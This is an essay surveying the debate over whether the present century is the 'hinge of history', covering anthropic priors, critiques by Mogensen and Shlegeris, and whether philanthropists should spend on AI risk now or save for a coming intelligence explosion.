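MacAskill found it striking that our being early supported the hinge hypothesis far more than the familiar arguments about when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do. Shulman thought this was an artefact of MacAskill's starting point. Bacteria have outnumbered humans by a factor of more than 10^24, and there are vastly more neutrinos than either. We could say that finding that we are human counts for 10^70 times as much as evidence as any analysis of AI, but we don't need to consider neutrinos to understand the risk from AI.

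Shulman's general point was that these enormous numbers cancel once we account for our actual situation. If two possible futures differ only in that one has twice as many people living in space long after us, both contain the same number of people in our position, so learning that we are in it doesn't favour either future. We then have to judge how likely a lock-in is this century from the concrete evidence about AI and other dangers.

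This cancellation fails if we use only the self-sampling assumption and count everyone in both futures, as the doomsday argument does. Adding the self-indication assumption restores it. Shulman acknowledged that a vast future also offers more opportunities for influence later, some of which might be greater than ours. But those opportunities don't make a lock-in this century any less likely, and he thought a substantial chance of lock-in gave us a good chance of being at the hinge.

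### Mogensen on whether the hinge requires a long future

Mogensen criticised the prior on different grounds in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), a reply to MacAskill later published in the journal *Analysis*. MacAskill's definition makes the hypothesis true only if an astronomical number of people will live. So if we knew it was true, we would know that humanity would survive, and reducing extinction risk would no longer be urgent. Parfit meant almost the opposite, because he called our time the hinge on the grounds that our survival depends on what we do.

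Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* future population be astronomical, which allows for a substantial chance of extinction soon. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the prior for being among the million most influential of them is the expected value of 1/N, not 1 divided by the expected value of N. Confusing the two is similar to a mistake MacAskill had corrected in his 2019 post.

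If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is about thirteen orders of magnitude larger than MacAskill's figure of 1 in a million trillion for a future of a trillion trillion people.

However, all of this increase comes from the possibility that humanity has almost no future. The probability that we are highly influential *and* that a vast future follows is as low as before. MacAskill could reply that people who believe in the Time of Perils usually expect us to survive it, so they still have to defend the joint claim that we are highly influential and have a vast future. Mogensen has shown that the hypothesis as Parfit understood it doesn't have an astronomically low prior, but the joint claim still needs the update from earliness.

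Mogensen also considers a version of the argument based on the past. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior for being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000. He replies that past people are irrelevant to whether we should spend or invest now, except as evidence about the future. In any case, MacAskill thinks we have more influence than anyone before us.

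That belief supports MacAskill's second argument, which he calls the inductive argument. An educated European in 1600 knew too little to do much for the long-run future, and had moral views we would now reject. Influence has grown with knowledge since then, so we should expect it to keep growing. Mogensen objects that MacAskill mainly compares the present with the past and says little about whether influence rose between earlier periods.

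He also finds MacAskill's definition of influence unclear. MacAskill says we should calculate the expected good using our own beliefs, but the ignorance of people in 1600 reduces their influence only if their beliefs matter too. Mogensen suggests using their beliefs to work out what they would have done if they had tried to do the most good, and our beliefs to judge how much good that would have done.

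The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. If investment means giving up immediate benefits for distant ones, nearly everything a longtermist does is investment. Mogensen adds that the value of investing may have risen as quickly as the value of direct spending, in which case the upward trend gives us no reason to wait.

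### How much evidence about AI is still needed

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked out how strong the evidence about AI has to be after allowing for our unusual position. He put the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%. He gave a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would arrive by 2100. If it did, he thought it at least 50% likely that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he thought it at least 50% likely that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 17%.

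If civilisation lasts for billions of years, a uniform prior gives this century less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most influential. Citing Shlegeris, Karnofsky argued that we should first take into account how early we are. He thought it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each of them about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. He described the remaining gap between that and 15% to 30% as roughly a factor of 100, though it is a factor of 150 to 300.

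Karnofsky thought other facts about this century narrowed the gap further. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and he estimated that it couldn't keep growing at its current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. Serious attempts to build AI are also less than a century old, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the work done on it up to then. He cited an Open Philanthropy report that estimated a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100, using this history and as little else about AI as possible. The report extended the reasoning behind Laplace's rule and applied it to a technology with a much clearer starting date than human history.

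A commenter objected that Karnofsky tended to treat the claim that transformative AI will arrive and the claim that this is the most important century as the same. The commenter thought that if several more revolutions of that size lie between us and a stable galactic civilisation, this century could be ten or even a hundred times less likely to be the most important.

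## What the dispute implies for working on AI risk now

Someone who wants to reduce AI risk can spend money on it now, or invest the money so that they or others can spend more later. MacAskill thinks longtermists should lean towards investing unless they have a special reason not to. If civilisation might last for billions of years, waiting a few centuries gives up very little of the future, and the money grows in the meantime. At a real return of 5% a year, it multiplies about 17,000 times in 200 years. Its share of the world economy grows much less, becoming about seven times as large over the same period if the return is one percentage point above economic growth.

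Later donors might also choose better. In MacAskill's example, you have a 60% chance of making the right decision about your money, and some future person would have an 80% chance. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so your decision has an expected value of 0.6 and theirs 0.8. You should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to let them decide.

Effective altruists call this strategy patient philanthropy. It could still be a mistake if we have exceptionally good opportunities that later people won't have.

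### The next thousand years

Greg Lewis pointed out in 2019 that it doesn't matter to a donor whether people a million years from now will have more influence than we do if we can't get money to them. In response, MacAskill considered a restricted claim, that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years. He accepts that this is much more plausible than the original hypothesis but still finds it unlikely, because the features that make our time unusual aren't unique to our century. People in the next few centuries will probably also live early in history, mostly on one planet, with a fast-growing economy.

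The improbability is quite modest, however, if the question is when longtermists should spend their money. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* supposes that the next 1,000 years contain one 20-year period in which they should do so. The prior chance that we are in that period is 1 in 50. A Bayes factor of about 5 would raise it to 10%, whereas MacAskill's chapter required a factor of 10 million. Counting people instead of periods gives a smaller prior, since the top million out of 100 billion people is 1 in 100,000. But donors only need to know whether this is a good period for spending, not where they rank among the people living in it.

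The astronomical priors have little direct bearing on when to spend. MacAskill says they could still matter indirectly, because if they make us doubt the Bostrom–Yudkowsky story about superintelligence, we lose one of the main reasons for spending soon. But Lukas's calculation showed that the size of the future cancels out once we account for how early we are.

### Will influence keep rising?

MacAskill's inductive argument, that influence has risen with knowledge and should keep rising, doesn't depend on how many people will ever live. If he is right, the people we could pass our money to would use it better than we can.

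MacAskill thinks we should prefer that the well-educated European of 1600 in his example had left their money to us. This person believed that witches could summon storms, werewolves lived in Belgium and piles of straw produced mice. They didn't know that an asteroid might hit the Earth, and could have done nothing about it. They thought that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than Christian European men, and regarded slavery as natural.

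MacAskill considers the comparison with 1920 or 1970 less clear-cut, but reaches the same conclusion. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and without it he doubts that anyone would have reliably put existential risk first. We still don't know how large a disaster it would take to kill everyone, how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one, or how to value tiny chances of enormous benefits.

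The case for waiting weakens over time, because MacAskill expects learning to slow down eventually, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

His argument relies on later people having better values as well as more knowledge. *Some initial thoughts* expresses some sympathy for the view that there is no moral progress, only moral fashion, and that recent societies seem better to us because they think more like us. If so, our descendants' values may drift away from ours, and we should spend the money while we still control it.

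Shlegeris agrees that influence is probably rising, and suspects that the year in which someone builds the first superintelligence will matter more than 2020 did. But he is mostly thinking of existential risk, which can't keep rising if humanity is to have a very long future. Even if it stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving a hundred centuries. Shlegeris thinks the decade he is writing in is probably not the most important one. But he thinks this is plausibly the most important century, so people should already be working on specific ways to make the crucial decade go well.

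The two positions are compatible if the wait is short. MacAskill's trend is a reason to wait until shortly before the decisive events, and Shlegeris wants people to prepare for them. The history of knowledge since 1600 does little to show how soon those events will come. Influence could also keep rising after the danger has passed if, as MacAskill suggests, later people find other ways to affect as much value, unless someone has already locked in their values permanently.

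### Does the low prior also count against saving?

Shlegeris had heard people use MacAskill's base-rates argument to support patient philanthropy, and he thinks this is a mistake. If money can grow exponentially for a very long time, people who live early are exceptionally important, because their investments have longer to grow and so can do far more good than almost everyone else's. So anyone who insists we can't be exceptionally important should also doubt that we can do exceptional good by investing.

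MacAskill accepted part of this. His definition of influence leaves out investment, but he agreed that a similar argument applies to it, and that now is almost certainly not the best time in all of history to invest. Earlier investors had more time for their money to grow, and later ones may know better how to set up a lasting foundation. But patient philanthropists still have reason to invest now if it does more good than spending the money today.

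He illustrated this with a small donor with 70 years left to live. If the best opportunities vary substantially from year to year, one year will be better than all the others, and the donor should give as much as possible in that year and save in the other 69. Spending now is therefore harder to justify than saving, because it requires believing that this year is among the best of the 70.

Shlegeris replied that patient philanthropy still implies something extraordinary about the present. On that view, we are so early in history that the best opportunities for giving are almost certainly ahead of us, so investing now does far more good than investing at most other times. MacAskill is right about what a donor has to believe to save. But a donor who thinks money invested today could have an enormous effect on the future can't also dismiss the importance of people alive today as too improbable.

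The 70-year example also assumes that you will recognise the best year when it comes. One commenter asked what a patient donor would do if the best opportunity so far appeared in year 19. The donor could spend everything and start saving again, or hold out for something better. The donor could also treat the choice as a "secretary problem", in which you see options one at a time, in random order, and can't go back to one you have rejected. With 70 options, the best strategy is to reject the first 26 or so and then take the first that beats them all, but this finds the best option only about 37% of the time. The commenter thought that if opportunities vary unpredictably, it is better to give every year, as some investors buy shares at regular intervals instead of trying to time the market. The commenter also found it odd to distrust our judgement of today's opportunities while trusting our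 judgement of later ones.

Another commenter raised two further problems with waiting. If a catastrophe or a lock-in of values happens in the meantime, you lose your entire investment. And because returns diminish, longtermists as a group shouldn't all wait for the same year. MacAskill had assumed a donor too small for diminishing returns to matter, which is reasonable for one person but not for a whole movement.

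The risk of losing the fund matters less if we measure its gains in money than if we measure them as a share of the world economy. Suppose the fund has a 1% chance of failing each year, which gives it a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. The expected gain in money is still about 2,300-fold, but the risk almost exactly cancels the sevenfold gain in the fund's share of the world economy.

### Preparing for an event you can foresee

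Shlegeris finds one argument for delay fairly persuasive, and he takes it from Ord. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later discover that AI was not the most important risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. If she had waited, she could have chosen better. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help.

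Other kinds of work are more valuable early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it should find out as soon as possible. Training is useful for longer if you do it at the start of a career. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, so adding people at the last minute wouldn't help much, though he was least certain about this.

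Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He offered these guesses to show how much timing could matter. He made an exception for early research that could show whether a risk was credible or attract mainstream academics to the subject.

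In 2020, Shlegeris expected people to do more useful work on AI risk once artificial general intelligence was closer. He therefore wanted to put more effort into building an AI safety field that could do good research in the years just before it arrived, and less into trying to do useful research straight away. He distinguished this from saving resources with no particular use in mind, which might mean waiting billions of years. Someone building a field is preparing for a specific event, which might be "a few decades away", and can work out which skills people will need.

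MacAskill was thinking about longer periods than Shlegeris at the time. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, he said that effective altruism shouldn't try to grow as fast as possible, the way a startup does. He said it was creating a culture that might be influential for a very long time, and that spreading a set of ideas was one of the few reliable ways to affect the world in 100 or 200 years. He therefore cared about getting the ideas right and staying on friendly terms with other value systems. Shlegeris's plan, by contrast, needs people who can do technical work when a particular technology arrives.

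### What shorter forecasts change

Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median leading researcher gave a 50% chance by 2050.

Some forecasts now give much shorter timelines, including one published in 2026 on the blog of Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a little under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, roughly double the writer's earlier estimate of 15%. The writer describes the new estimate as unstable, and Shlegeris may not share it.

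If full automation comes that soon, Ord's reasoning now favours more direct work. Nearsightedness is less of a problem when researchers can study systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. A recruit who needs five years of training may be ready too late, and has little time to recruit anyone else. Shlegeris advised building a field that would be ready in the years before AGI, which on a two-year forecast means using the field that already exists.

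But a 30% chance by the end of 2028 leaves a 70% chance that full automation comes later or not at all, and in those cases training and recruitment still have time to produce results. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people working on the problem should choose their mix of projects accordingly. Ramez Naam has argued that AI isn't about to start improving itself explosively, as the economics writer Noah Smith notes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

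### MacAskill's new case for waiting

By 2025, MacAskill also expected much faster progress. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He also argued that the next five to ten years are "a special time" because investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so AI should progress unusually fast while it lasts. This argument singles out a particular decade, whereas he had objected in his chapter that the usual arguments didn't distinguish the present from the next few centuries.

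He also admitted that he had misjudged some early work on AI. He attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating because he thought the ideas were too speculative to have much impact. He now considers that work enormously influential, and hopes to do something similar for neglected problems that advanced AI will cause. His reversal is a reason to be wary of dismissing research as premature, although Ord's exceptions for early work would cover much of what Bostrom did. MacAskill thinks we can leave many, but not all, of the new problems to superintelligent AI. His *Idea* (2026) proposes an international convention at which countries that had verifiably paused AI development would draft treaties on AI safety, resources in space and the rights of digital beings.

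MacAskill still thinks large donors should save most of their money, but now for years instead of centuries. In Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson argue that donors should wait until the period of very rapid AI progress to spend most of it. Their investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and AI workers could do jobs that charities now struggle to fill. MacAskill and Davidson think the case is much weaker for small donors. They also discuss the danger that donors' values will change while they wait, and MacAskill worries that learning to give well on a large scale may take real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

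*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggests large donors might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%, because other future donors also own AI shares and their money will grow just as fast. In her example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If they wait until it has grown to $10 billion, they may be competing with $1 trillion a year, and their share will be 1%. She also thinks that organisations need time to develop and that donors need practice.

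MacAskill told the *Sunday Times* that "a huge unlock of charitable money" would arrive over the next year, following Anthropic's stock market flotation (quoted in nescio13, 2026, *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*). This supports Carol N's point that other donors' money will dilute the savings. But the dilution matters less if AI labour greatly increases the number of useful things money can buy.

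Saving in AI shares is also risky. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that major AI safety funders are heavily exposed. One person he consulted relayed an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another comment suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because AI safety funding could be less valuable if AI had stalled.

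The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter quoted under Carol N's post, objected that money saved for the intelligence explosion would come too late, because by then either humanity would have lost or things would be going well and there would be plenty of money. Carol N replied that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, and that he cares more about reaching the best of them than about preventing extinction. On that view, it makes sense to keep money for the period when people may be deciding how to use AI's power. Donors who mainly want to stop AI from taking over have much less reason to wait, because the work they fund must be finished before AI systems capable of taking over exist.
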